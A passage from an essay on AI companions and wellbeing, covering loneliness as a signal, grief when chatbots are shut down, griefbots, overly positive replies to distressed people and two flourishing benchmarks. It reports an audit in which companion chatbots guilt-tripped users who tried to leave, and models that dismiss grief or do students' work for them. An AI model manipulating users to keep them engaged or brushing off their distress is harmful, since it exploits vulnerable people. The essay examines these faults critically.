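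The link with deliberate use has a similar problem. Someone whose life is going well may do most things deliberately, including opening a chatbot. More than 70% of the people in the first survey weren't in the second, and those who had given up on Claude may have been less likely to answer. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the findings, although it published an unflattering one.

None of the four measures records what people feel from day to day, so a user who cried most evenings could have given the same answers as one who never cried. The study therefore provides more evidence about flourishing than about average mood or emotional range.

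### Loneliness as a signal

In these studies, a fall in loneliness mostly counts as a good result. The neuroscientist John Cacioppo thought of loneliness as a signal, like hunger or thirst. Being cut off from other people was dangerous for our ancestors, and on his theory the pain of loneliness pushed them to repair their relationships or find new ones. Anxiety and sadness have the same kind of function in other theories.

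In a 2025 essay in *The New Yorker*, the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that AI companions could remove the push that loneliness gives people to repair their relationships. For example, a woman who feels lonely after a quarrel with her sister has a reason to apologise. If a chatbot soothes her loneliness every night, she may never ring, and the quarrel will still be unresolved when she needs her sister.

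If Bloom is right, people who get relief from an AI should do less to look after their relationships. The evidence for this is mixed. People who used an agreeable AI felt less need to discuss a problem further, but over three weeks they spent as much time with others as the neutral group did. In the week-long companion experiment, the relief didn't build up, so loneliness may return soon enough to prompt people to tend those relationships, unless they open the app again instead.

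Those who gave up AI saw more of other people, but loneliness doesn't seem to have been the reason, since they became less lonely. Some of them contacted someone because they needed a recipe or a second opinion. For people who use AI mainly for tasks, the larger risk may be losing such ordinary reasons to call someone, rather than losing the loneliness that might prompt a call. No trial has yet tested Bloom's argument directly by relieving people's loneliness and then recording whether they reconciled with those they had quarrelled with.

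Loneliness is a useful signal only to someone who can act on it. A bedridden woman of ninety who has outlived her friends learns nothing from another lonely night, and Bloom accepts that it would be cruel to deny AI companions to people in her position. Relief might also make it easier for people with long-term loneliness to see others. Cacioppo found that such loneliness makes people more alert to signs of rejection, which can make them withdraw further.

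It can be hard to know who has no one. The bedridden woman may have a nephew who would visit if asked. Li's trial also suggests that messages from a stranger can sometimes do what a chatbot can't. The widower isn't in her position, because he has a daughter, a sister-in-law and several old friends. An assistant could comfort him tonight and still ask on Sunday whether he had phoned any of them.

### Companions that vanish and companions that never end

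People can also grieve for an AI. Do and colleagues studied 30 occasions when a company shut down or changed a chatbot that people used for companionship. Posts in the affected Reddit communities immediately showed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal expression. Several of these rose more when the change removed more of what had sustained the relationship. Except where users lost all access, the study included only changes that had already provoked a documented bad reaction, so the results can't show how often such changes upset users. They do suggest that people who come to rely on an assistant as their main comfort can be hurt in a new way, when a company changes it or shuts it down.

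Some companies make it harder for users to leave. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to end a conversation. Some chatbots tried to make users feel guilty for neglecting them. These tactics increased engagement in an experiment with the general public, but when people stay out of guilt, their staying is little evidence that the conversation was good for them.

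A simulation of a dead person may never have to end. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of a natural ending as a potentially harmful trait, and mentions Eternime, a defunct start-up that tried to make replicas of dead relatives that would "live forever". The paper presents its claims about harm as hypotheses to test, and the existing interviews with mourners can't settle them. If Cholbi is right that grief helps people understand how a relationship has changed, a replica that forgave a widower in his wife's voice might keep him from accepting that she can no longer forgive him. It might also let him say something he had never managed to tell her. Shear's therapy for prolonged grief also includes an imagined conversation with the dead person, but a therapist is there to help, and the treatment ends.

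### Cheerful replies to unhappy people

An assistant can also fail at the moment of comfort by being too positive. Almajed and ALdayel (2025), in *Incongruent Positivity*, collected 745 Reddit conversations, about half from forums on grief and stress and the rest from forums on relationships and general advice. For each post, they compared a human reply with one from a language model, and had trained annotators look for three faults:

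- A dismissive reply treats the person as overreacting. For example, it tells someone overwhelmed by homework to stop overthinking and move on.
- A minimising reply offers generic advice for a serious problem, such as telling a burned-out student that everyone goes through this and to drink more water.
- An unrealistic reply promises too much, such as telling someone who has failed a test three times that self-belief will fix everything.

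The model showed these faults more often than people did, especially in conversations about grief and anxiety. But it was Llama 3.2 1B, which is far smaller than the assistants most people use now. For the grief and stress forums, the study also used the human reply that readers had ranked highest, so it compared a weak model with some of the best human answers.

The study is more useful for identifying the fault than for showing how common it is today. The fault also doesn't count only against hedonism. A mourner who hears that everything happens for a reason will probably feel worse, so an assistant that aimed at good moods should learn not to say it. The views differ over a skilful distraction that does cheer him up, and the three labels don't cover that case.

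### What the benchmarks score

Trials with real people are slow, so developers often compare models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests. Two are intended to assess whether AI supports human flourishing. Hilliard and colleagues created the Flourishing AI Benchmark, and Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues introduced ImpactBench in October 2026 in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*.

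| | Flourishing AI Benchmark | ImpactBench |
|---|---|---|
| Test material | 1,229 questions | 48,540 simulated conversations |
| Models in the first results | 28 | 10 |
| What it scores | Answers, on seven dimensions of flourishing | Behaviour, on 809 metrics |
| Who scores it | Fixed answers, and language models playing experts | A language model, with human experts reviewing some cases |
| Overall result | Best models scored 72 out of 100 | Models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided undesirable behaviour in 53.1% |

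The Flourishing AI Benchmark combines its seven dimension scores using a geometric mean, the seventh root of their product, so one very low score reduces the result much more than it would reduce an ordinary average. A model that scored 90 on six dimensions and 5 on relationships would have an ordinary average of 78 but a geometric mean just under 60, slightly below that of a model scoring 60 on everything. Some of the questions come from professional licensing exams, so part of the score reflects professional knowledge rather than how a model treats people.

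ImpactBench is closer to ordinary use because it tests models over several turns of conversation. Emotional support was one of the models' strengths, but they did worst on learning and skills, where they showed the desirable behaviour in 45.9% of tests and avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 16.3%. A model might, for example, do a student's work instead of helping her work it out. If models often do this with real users, it could help explain why some young Claude users feel they are losing skills, though neither study tests that connection.

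Both benchmarks score a model's words against ideas about what helps people, without measuring what any user feels, and in ImpactBench even the user is simulated. The scores ImpactBench gets from a language model matched the judgment of most of the human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. That agreement shows that the model and the experts recognised the same behaviour, but not whether the behaviour made anyone's life better. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to high-scoring and low-scoring models and follow them for months.

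Emotional range isn't among the first benchmark's seven dimensions or the second's main areas. A model could score well on emotional support by acknowledging the widower's sadness in every test conversation, but neither benchmark would show whether he could still feel that sadness after a year of such conversations. The trials with real people measured loneliness, satisfaction and general mood, but not whether people were still sad when something sad happened and pleased when something went well.
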